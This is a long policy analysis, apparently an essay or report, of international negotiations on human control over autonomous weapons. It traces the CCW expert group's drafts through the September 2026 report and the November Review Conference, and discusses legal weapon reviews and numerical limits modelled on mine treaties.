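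Replacing "control" with "command" doesn't help much, because someone would still have to say when command is meaningful. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes "command" as the better idea, and calls it paradoxical to build autonomous weapons and then limit their autonomy to keep them under control.

By 2025 Article 36 could point to specific rules in the Chair's draft. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* picks out these elements of effective rules:

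- Users make informed legal and moral assessments and take responsibility.
- The weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- Limits apply to the types of targets, duration, area and scale.
- The system doesn't change without meaningful human control.

It also calls for adding a rule that users must adequately understand the weapon and its likely effects where they use it.

These rules are much more useful to a commander than the phrase alone, but some vagueness remains. One of them contains the term it is supposed to explain, and "adequately" needs defining as much as "meaningful" does. States could replace such words with numbers, such as one hour and 300 square kilometres, but a limit that suits the open sea would be reckless in a city. They would need different numbers for different settings, which is roughly what Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

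More importantly, the disagreement is mainly about what the rules should require, not about vague wording. Russia's list of eight means also includes limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Article 36 understands these limits in much the same way but wants to make them binding on every state. Roorda disagrees with Amoroso and Tamburrini about whether a person must choose the particular target, though they understand each other well enough, and a precise rule would have to take one side. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025) mapped the 2024 talks and found deadlock over how to put human control into practice. Clearer wording would show governments exactly what they are refusing, which may be one reason some prefer to argue about the term.

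### Turning the accounts into tests

Researchers have begun to turn these ideas into checkable requirements. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) applies Boutin and Woodcock's list of six characteristics to the way armies command today. They include understanding how a system interacts with its environment, monitoring its reliability and defining its targets and restrictions precisely. The paper concludes that current practice already gives commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control. A checklist like this would be more convincing if it also identified practices that fail.

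*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes further by proposing a score with a pass mark. The score covers whether people can understand, predict and override a cyber weapon, whether they have time to do so, and whether they can audit it afterwards. The ability to override carries the most weight, so the score favours direct control. The paper attributes this emphasis to work by Heather Roff and Moyes, but Moyes's 2016 paper says only that intervention may be necessary on longer missions.

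How researchers combine the ratings matters as much as what they measure. Suppose a munition that nobody can recall scores 0.9 out of 1 on four qualities and 0.1 on overriding. A plain average gives it 0.74. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes a live score for human control over military AI agents, uses the lowest measure as the total, and on that principle the munition would score 0.1. The result therefore depends on a judgment, made beforehand, about whether good planning can make up for being unable to recall the munition.

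Most attempts to measure tracking involve cars. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether a driving model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, without examining the model's internal workings. Testers could similarly show a munition the same radar with and without a van beside it. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) turns reasons such as obeying traffic rules into mathematical functions with adjustable weights. For a weapon, someone would have to decide how much weight to give a civilian's life relative to destroying a radar. Two governments could choose very different weights and both report good tracking.

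A weapon can also respond well to its immediate instructions but badly to the purpose behind them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in general. If a ceasefire begins forty minutes into the hour, the commander no longer wants to destroy anything. The munition may still find and hit a hostile radar exactly as the commander specified, and a test that counted only correct hits would record this as a success.

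Tests also have to include the human operators. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) put drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car and compared their sense of control with measurements of what happened. The comparison is important because operators may feel in control when they aren't. No one seems to have done a convincing equivalent for weapons. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence software, describes meaningful human control as a legal and engineering requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It calls for defence agencies to run studies with real operators over the communications they would have in combat. For the munition on the coast, that would mean testing the operator's abort button while somebody jams the link.

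## What follows if each state chooses its own form of control?

Suppose an army tests the munition's abort button under jamming and finds that it works in 70% of trials. Under national discretion, the government that wants to use the munition decides whether that is good enough, and it need not tell anybody the figure. Even someone who accepts that limits on where and how long a munition operates sometimes protect civilians as well as an operator does may doubt that each government should judge its own controls.

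### The case for leaving the choice to states

Weapons and missions differ too much for a single method of control. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), the United Nations transcript of the Group's last session, Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. The United Arab Emirates asked states not to prescribe one model of control for all circumstances. China said there could be no uniform standard for a "responsible" chain of command, because countries understand the word differently and legal obligations are internal affairs.

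Differences between weapons are a weak argument for discretion, since "if-then" rules like Amoroso and Tamburrini's could allow for them. Differences between countries are a better one. A rich navy may be able to keep a satellite link to a munition 200 kilometres away, while a poorer one has to rely on a timer. A treaty that demanded the link would take the weapon away from the poorer navy only. (People living near the radar might reply that a poor country's munition is no less dangerous to them.)

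States already implement IHL in their own ways, writing their own military manuals and training their own officers. Additional Protocol I requires them to make legal advisers available to commanders, but does not specify how to organise those advisers. Officers tend to follow procedures they have practised for years, so a rule that fits those procedures may protect civilians better than a stricter, unfamiliar one.

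Governments can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If the enemy learns that the munition stops searching after two hours, the radar crew can switch off the radar and wait. If the enemy learns the target profile, it can build better decoys.

Finally, a method fixed by treaty may become outdated. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which no person can abort the attack, but that software on board an autonomous weapon could still do so. The munition on the coast cannot recognise a camper van. A later model might recognise one and turn away five seconds before impact, when an operator's command would arrive too late. If a treaty accepted only an operator's veto, this better safeguard would not count towards compliance, and one government could block an amendment where states work by consensus. This is the best argument for discretion, but it counts only against fixing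 methods, and states could still agree on what the methods must achieve.

### Governments as judges of their own weapons

Pakistan raised the main objection at the same United Nations session. A draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that a state could meet this condition by making the determination in good faith, even if it had little ability to restrain the weapon. It did not want the measures of control to become "a menu from which states may select according to convenience". Sri Lanka feared that armies would cite the operational context to justify lowering their standards during a war.

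Belgium gave an example of how loosely a government could read such a text. If a weapon may change its mission once "a human" has authorised the change, the weapon could send a proposed change to an employee of the manufacturer for approval. Belgium wanted the text to specify that the human must be someone who operates the system.

In September 2026, Austria warned the United Nations meeting about a "myriad of national approaches". These could undermine the law by leaving governments unable to criticise each other. If forty governments each define control differently, none can easily show that another has too little of it.

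Allies would have a more practical problem, because their weapons could behave differently in the same attack. Suppose two countries attack the coastal radars together. One requires an operator who can call the munition back, and the other accepts a timer. When the enemy jams the links, the first country's munitions turn back and the second's continue. The stricter country may also have supplied the intelligence for an attack that its own rules forbid. Coalitions can manage such differences. Britain and Canada have banned anti-personnel mines and still fight alongside the United States, which has not. But the terms of the mine ban are public, and it would be much harder to plan around an ally's secret rules about control.

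Competition could also push standards down. If keeping an operator in every attack slows an army down, and its enemy no longer does this, the army may stop too, even if both would have preferred to keep their operators. This is a prediction about incentives, and armies also have an incentive to want reliable weapons, because a munition that attacks the wrong radar wastes money and may kill friendly troops. But that incentive does more to protect an army's own soldiers than civilians on the other side. A treaty would not end the competition if the main military powers stayed out, and Singapore told the September meeting that such a treaty would hardly be effective.

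Human Rights Watch's comparison with cluster munitions is about how far to trust a government's assurances. Defenders of cluster munitions often said that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert. But Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that once states had these weapons, they repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Its speaker had seen the effects in populated areas in every conflict where the speaker had documented their use.

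A geographical limit in the software is a stronger safeguard than a promise, but if each state chooses its own controls, the government that installs the limit can also remove it. The United States relaxed its own rule on cluster munitions in a similar way. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only those that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, with too few replacements in stock, it dropped the deadline.

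A ministry can change its own policy overnight and in secret. States can also leave treaties, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently did with the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but those five had to announce their withdrawal and wait six months.

### Legal reviews in practice

Governments that favour discretion often point to legal reviews as the safeguard. Russia says it reviews its weapons under its national procedures, according to Mako's article for the Lieber Institute.

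Nobody seems to know how many states review their weapons. According to a 2015 SIPRI report quoted by the German organisation IMI (2015), only 12 to 15 of the 174 parties to Additional Protocol I were known to have a review mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives "fewer than 20", but takes the figure from a 2019 article. Some states may review weapons without telling anyone, but even if the real number were 60, about two thirds of the parties would be neglecting a duty they have accepted.

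Being a party to the Protocol is also a poor guide to whether a state conducts reviews. In another United Nations transcript, Ukraine notes that some parties have no review procedures, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones. Israel and the United States are the only non-parties Buchan knows to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

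States publish little about their weapon reviews. By 2016 six had briefly outlined their procedures in the talks on autonomous weapons, according to Article 36 (2016). *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of seven European countries, New Zealand and the United States, based on the authorities' answers to a questionnaire. Australia published a guide in 2024. Such documents show who conducts a review and how, but states usually keep the reviews themselves secret, so outsiders seldom learn whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon, or why.

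A standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field can carry out a review, though Buchan doubts that a commander would have the expertise to review AI. Reviewers may face test results that even the engineers cannot explain, and have to anticipate tricks such as altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. SIPRI (2015) warned that testing autonomous weapons takes significant technical and financial resources, which some states lack.

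If the engineers cannot satisfy the reviewers, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as purely defensive use, predictable surroundings or direct human control at all times. A national review can therefore demand direct control even where no treaty does. But if one country's reviewers required an operator for the munition on the coast and another's accepted a timer, both could say they had complied with Article 36. A government that finds no separate duty of human control in international law has no reason to make its reviewers test for one.

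Countries also differ over what needs a legal review. Buchan argues that software such as Lavender falls under Article 36 because it helps people choose targets, which makes it a "means of warfare". The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Two allies could therefore use the same target-listing program even though only one of them had reviewed it.

Weapons that change after approval are the hardest to review. States disagreed about which changes should trigger a new review. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS covered modifications with a "significant impact". Britain preferred "material", the term reviewers generally use, while Stop Killer Robots wanted "significant" deleted because it could invite permissive readings. The Group's final report left the provision out. Ireland told the United Nations meeting that it was disappointed, and France and the United States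 called the matter unfinished.

Buchan also favours requiring a new review only when a weapon has changed materially. A program that used to defend its owner's network would need one if it now attacks the enemy's, but a drone that engineers have made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives.

A test of whether each update makes a material change could miss gradual change. Suppose each weekly update raises the share of civilian radars that a munition mistakes for hostile ones by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks material, but after a year the share has risen from 1% to more than 6%. Reviewers could catch this by comparing each version with the one they last approved, not with the previous week's. A treaty could require that comparison without making any state reveal its software.

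Other reforms would make reviews more open. Article 36 listed several ideas from other kinds of regulation, including publishing some results, reopening a review when new evidence of harm appears, and involving independent bodies in enforcement. Britain hopes that states will build confidence by voluntarily sharing how they conduct reviews, and SIPRI thinks greater transparency could become a "virtuous circle". This may happen, but the states with the weakest reviews have the least reason to share information about them.

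### Fixing the result and leaving the method open

States could instead agree on what control must achieve and let each government decide how to achieve it. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel proposed something like this when it asked for the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than on how people make decisions. But the outcome it named was compliance with IHL, which is already required of states.

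The ICRC's version requires more, because it wanted every listed measure to be compulsory, including the ability to limit the area and duration of a weapon's operation. But the ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum for either. A state could then not use a munition that can't be limited in these ways, but it could choose the limits itself. The United States took an intermediate position. It regarded a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and limits on civilian harm as always necessary, but thought that how thorough they must be depends on what is feasible.

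States have been much more specific about mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids them to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention does not specify the mechanism, so a designer may choose to sink the mine or disable its fuse. States whose mines could not yet do this promised to convert them as soon as possible. But the convention applies only if every country fighting in a war has joined it, so if one has not, the others are not bound by the rule.

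Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which states adopted in 1996, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, so several governments that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons have accepted binding numerical limits for mines.

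The back-up also makes the limit easier to test. Testing the one-in-a-thousand limit directly would again take about 3,000 trials without a failure. But if the two mechanisms fail independently, a 10% failure rate for self-destruction and a 1% failure rate for the back-up give a combined rate of one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). About 29 trials of self-destruction and 299 of the back-up, all without a failure, would support those two rates.

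The same protocol is much vaguer about scattered anti-vehicle mines. They need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the back-up must stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. In September 2026, the United States recommended this provision as a model for autonomous weapons, arguing that IHL does not set abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate.

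### Could autonomous weapons have a figure too?

The easiest requirement to put a number on would be that a weapon stops on time. A treaty could say, for example, that no more than one munition in a thousand may still be able to strike after its time limit. Engineers can test a timer without targets, and it should work much the same near a town as in a desert. States would still have to agree on the test conditions, because trials can understate how often a weapon fails in use. Israel's M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in its trials.

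A time limit that starts when the operator loses control, as in 1907, would be harder to apply. In an hour, a mine drifting on a current of two knots travels 3.7 kilometres. A munition flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 90 seconds, so an hour is far too long for the munition. The enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the radio links until every munition in the area had disarmed itself. Armies that want autonomous weapons because of jamming would be unlikely to agree to that. A time limit that starts at launch avoids the jamming problem, since the enemy cannot trigger the countdown.

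A single figure for how often a weapon chooses the right target would mean much less, because the error rate depends on how many civilian radars are nearby. States would have to agree on test settings and keep the details from developers, who could otherwise tune a weapon to pass. They might more easily agree that each army must set its own pass mark before the trials begin. This would prevent an army from learning that its abort button works 70% of the time and then deciding that 70% is enough.

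Politics is also an obstacle. China objected even to a text that named duration and geographical scope without giving numbers, because it found these terms too limiting. The 1996 figures, like any timer, limit only how long the danger lasts, so a mine that meets both limits can still kill a child on its first day.

### What could outsiders check?

Doctrine is the easiest thing to check, because a government can publish it without revealing much to an enemy. Critics can then compare what the government has promised with what the armed forces do.

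Test records would show more, but states guard them. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that nothing in the Group's final report should require states to share source code or training data. A state could keep both private and still disclose the number of trials, their settings, the pass mark and the number of failures. When it approves the weapon, it could also give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the full test report, so that investigators who later received the report could confirm that nobody had changed it.

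Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed in a joint statement that states keep operational logs to reconstruct how a weapon functioned, according to the United Nations transcript. This is difficult with a loitering munition, which destroys its own log when it explodes, and jamming may prevent any copy from reaching the base. The launch record survives, however, and includes the permitted area, the time limit, the software version and the name of the person who gave the order. Investigators could use it to establish at least whether a strike fell outside the permitted area.

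The December draft would have required effective "internal" mechanisms for investigating incidents. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate isn't purely a domestic matter. The word matters because a government that investigates itself can withhold the findings. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

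Without the army's cooperation, outsiders have to rely on what the weapon leaves behind:

| Requirement | Could a treaty attach a figure? | What could outsiders learn without the army's records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The munition disarms at its time limit | Yes, a maximum failure rate | Clearance teams may find munitions that are still armed |
| It stays inside its area | Yes, a maximum distance and failure rate under specified jamming | Where it struck, but not where the box was |
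| It attacks only the intended type of target | Only for agreed test settings | What it hit, but not what the software took it for |
| An operator can call it back | Yes, a maximum delay while the link works | Very little |
| A person approves the strike | No, somebody either approved it or didn't | Almost nothing, unless the crew talks |

The requirements for direct control, in the last two rows, are the hardest for outsiders to check. They can't tell from the wreckage of an exploded munition whether anyone approved the strike, whereas a munition found still armed the next day is good evidence that its timer failed.

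## What have states agreed so far?

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report by consensus, so neither the United States nor Russia blocked it. The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. Governments were still arguing about the order of those four words in the final week of negotiations. The report is not legally binding, and it contains no standard comparable to the failure rates that states accepted for mines in 1996.

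### Seven years of drafts

In 2019 the Group added an eleventh guiding principle, according to SIPRI. Under this principle, "human–machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. Both steering a munition and testing one count as interaction, so the principle rules out almost no form of control. The United States helped draft the 2019 principles and has cited them ever since, according to the Lieber Institute.

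The 2024 rolling text went much further. According to Digital Watch's summary, it would have prohibited the use of any LAWS that operates without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In the coastal example, a launch without enough human control would have been unlawful in itself, even if the munition had hit a military radar and hurt no civilians.

The GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December 2025 no longer contained that prohibition. It said instead that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through listed measures. This made control a means of obeying other rules, as Australia and the United Kingdom had described it. The draft kept a separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

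In 2026 the Chair issued another rolling text on 5 June and draft reports on 7 July and 3 September, all listed by UNODA. The July draft still referred to human judgement and control. During the final week, the Chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

The table compares the versions. Its last row is based on the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, where In den Bosch presented the adopted report a week later and delegations commented on it.

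| Version | Phrase | Does "human" qualify "control"? | Duties or recommendations? | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Human–machine interaction | The principle does not mention control | Recommendation | None in particular |
| Rolling text, 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | Yes | Duty not to use a LAWS without it | Obligations before use and throughout the weapon's life |
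| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Yes | Control "is needed", but the measures are recommendations | Chain of command; limits on targets, time, area and engagements; no significant change to the mission without a human; deactivation or self-destruction; a defined perimeter |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Yes | Control is required, but states disputed the force of the measures | Similar, with predictability and reliability added |
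| Draft report, 3 September 2026 | Control and human judgment | Not in the phrase itself | Still disputed | Similar, with human authorisation of "material" changes |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Control and human judgment | Not in the phrase itself | Control is required, in a report that binds nobody | Some basic measures, including steps against bias; nothing on predictability, reliability, changes to the mission or reviews of modified weapons |

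Norway said that the final report lists only some of the measures relevant to human control. The ICRC complained that the report restates general principles of international humanitarian law, when developers and users need specific operational guidance. It is unclear from these descriptions how much the report still contains of the limits on targets, time and area, which matter most to the commander on the coast.

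### Must the control be human?

The word "human" covers both judgement and control in the older phrase, but only judgement in the new one. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended linking the word to both.

Delegations argued about this during the final week, according to a United Nations transcript. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that IHL compliance may require, and that keeping human judgement is what matters. Israel welcomed the change because people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control of the weapon. The United States had objected in May 2025 to combining the two ideas "in a single package", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

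Suppose again that software on a ship detects a munition drifting towards an airport and disarms it. Under the older phrase, the state would have to show how a person controlled the munition. Under the new one, the software could provide that control, as long as people had judged the attack beforehand. Allowing this might save lives, because software can react faster than any operator.

But software that can stop an attack may also be able to extend it, for example by enlarging the box. If that also counts as control, the munition ends up on a mission nobody has assessed. A rule that a person must authorise such changes would largely prevent this. The drafts included such a rule, but it isn't in the final report.

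The rest of the paragraph makes the change less harmful. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text clarified that humans exercise the control. After the adoption, Italy described this control as "exercised directly or indirectly". A government would therefore find it hard to argue that no human control is required, but it could still argue that the engineer who programmed the ship's software controls the munition indirectly. Bangladesh had already warned that the words "directly or indirectly" should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

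A week later, delegates were describing the text differently. In the UN transcript, Brazil and the ICRC refer to "control and human judgment", while Peru refers to "human control and judgment". Interpreters may have introduced some of the variation. Human Rights Watch also writes that the report affirms the need for "human control and judgment", although it had lost that argument.

The Group also changed which law the control is meant to uphold. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL". Panama and Bangladesh wanted to keep a broad reference that would include human rights law, while Israel wanted to mention only IHL, to avoid importing obligations from other bodies of law. According to in den Bosch, the final report says control must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United Kingdom had pointed out that similar words appear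 in the preamble of the CCW, which every party has accepted. The paragraph therefore seems not to protect people from their own police using autonomous weapons in peacetime.

### The last two days

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his cuts, according to another United Nations transcript. He had removed a paragraph whose December version said states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" would be worse because it risked turning existing obligations into advice.

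Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but remained willing to work with the draft. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum and warned that deleting or diluting any more of its substance could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". By Friday night the text had been cut and diluted further, but Switzerland and Brazil still let the report pass.

The Washington Post reported in September that American and Russian negotiators had secured the removal of three things: predictability and reliability, ethical considerations, and human verification of targets identified by AI. The drafts and the delegates' statements support the first two claims.

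The rolling text included predictability and reliability in the spring of 2025, when Russia objected to them. The December 2025 draft contains neither word, so Brazil was mistaken when it said in September 2026 that all previous versions had included them. According to Ireland, they were back by 5 June 2026, and on 3 September Armenia thanked the Chair for retaining "safeguards concerning reliability". They must have been removed in the last day and a half. The deletion therefore looks more like part of an unresolved dispute than the loss of something settled over three years.

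The December draft asked states to show ethical considerations "due regard" within the chain of command. Ireland and Panama both confirmed that the final report omits these considerations.

Human verification is harder to trace. If the Post's phrase is literal, the deleted rule would have required a person to check each target after the software had found it, which is close to direct control of every attack. The December draft asked only for a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The commander on the coast could do that the evening before the launch. Ireland, Norway, Brazil and France do not mention verification of targets in their accounts of what the report lacks. The Post may have been describing the December clause, or a stronger version that appeared briefly in 2026, but little in the surviving drafts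 suggests that states ever came close to agreeing to require a check of every target.

Other deletions may matter more for indirect control:

- A person no longer has to authorise material changes to the mission or the targets. Norway and France both noted the gap.
- States no longer have to review weapons again after modifying them.
- The prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit is gone, according to Brazil, though IHL still forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit.

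The first of these seems to have disappeared within hours. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye was still recording its understanding of paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters that a person had authorised, on Friday afternoon. In den Bosch then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing a meeting as if its last permitted day had not ended, and asked everyone to return at half past seven.

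Without these rules, the limits set before a launch are much less dependable. A commander may set careful limits, but the report doesn't require the munition to stay within them, or anyone to recheck software that engineers have updated since the legal review. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the framework also places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous weapons, even though much of indirect control consists of what those companies design. The paper recommends continuous legal review of materially modified systems, which is roughly what states had just removed.

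Austria complained the following week that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought "many partly fundamental changes" to the table "at last minute". Human Rights Watch named two of them, writing that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had weakened the text. The American delegate gave a milder explanation, that the Group had run out of time on modifications and other topics. Both explanations can be true, since last-day objections leave other delegations little time to respond.

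### What Türkiye put on record

Türkiye agreed to join the consensus on conditions that it asked the Chair to record. It said that references to control and human judgement do not create "new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that states should not read them as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the word "must" in the text only restates duties that a state already has. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, has fewer of these duties than most states. It also denied that accepting the text amounted to recognising customary law.

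An understanding like this doesn't change the report for anyone else. It does make it harder to use the report against Türkiye later.

Many others shared Türkiye's view that human control need not be direct. Singapore had argued earlier in the week that constant human control contradicts the notion of autonomy. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without continuous supervision. Canada said that control can be direct or indirect, and can be exercised before or during the attack. The ICRC also agreed, and credited Switzerland, Ireland and France with making the same point that morning.

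Nobody seems to have recorded the opposite reading, that the text requires a person to be involved in every strike. Ireland came closest when it proposed that people should stay able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates, which Singapore countered with its air-defence example. Austria said after the adoption that humans "must always remain in control", but it has never held that this control has to be direct.

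States disagreed about the measures. The ICRC wanted all of them to be compulsory, while Canada did not think states were already obliged to take them, or to take all of them together. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "include inter alia" would make essential safeguards optional. A state could choose a timer and leave out the radio link under Canada's reading, but under the ICRC's the commander would need both limits and the ability to deactivate the munition.

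States also disagreed on the broader question of what the report is for. Türkiye said that it should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, but most of the delegations that spoke the following week treated it as a step towards such an instrument or a basis for it.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", is about the definition of a LAWS, but the subtitle fits the paragraphs on control at least as well.

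### Where this leaves the two claims

The agreed text lets people exercise control directly or indirectly, which supports the claim that indirect control can be enough. Even the ICRC, which wanted far stricter rules, told the Group that the law does not always require direct control. But states did not agree on when indirect control is enough, so a commander using a missile-defence gun at sea and one using a munition over a town could both cite the text.

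States have not agreed on whether each may choose its own form of control. Russia repeated its claim that they may do so the week after the report was adopted, but presented this as its own unchanged position, not as something the Group had accepted. The report does reject an extreme version of the claim, in which a government could decide that a weapon needs no control at all, but it settles very little between that and a common standard. Because the report sets no thresholds and is not binding, governments will go on choosing for themselves, as Russia wanted, until states agree on something firmer.

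The United States moved somewhat further than Russia. In 2025 its delegates argued that control is one way, but not the only way, to meet IHL duties. In September 2026 they praised the Group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL. They may have changed their minds, or the new word order may have made the sentence easier to accept.

### The November conference

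In its report, the Group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

By early September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland said that renewing the old mandate would not be enough. Other governments wanted more discussion first. India suggested a forum where states could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. The United States wanted several years of discussion, more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges would show how states use their discretion but would not limit it.

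On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, proposed that states negotiate a treaty and finish a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the plan provided for fifteen days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, up from the ten days a year the Group had been meeting. Seven countries from different regions had asked for twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

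Six days after Schialer's proposal, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly has adopted one every year since 2023. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirmed that international human rights law applies to these weapons, which the Group in Geneva could not agree to include in its control paragraphs. A single state cannot block an Assembly resolution, but the resolution doesn't bind the states that vote for it. A better measure of support for a treaty is the 98 states that had backed a legally binding instrument by the middle of the Review Conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

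The talks required consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The talks ended with only minimal agreement, as described in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

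The remaining mandate is to write the text of an instrument. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and will themselves recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). This goes further than another round of discussion because the Group now has to produce rules, not just elements of them. It can restore what it deleted in September, including the rule on changes to the mission. But the experts also work by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation to make the text binding, as they blocked the treaty mandate in November.
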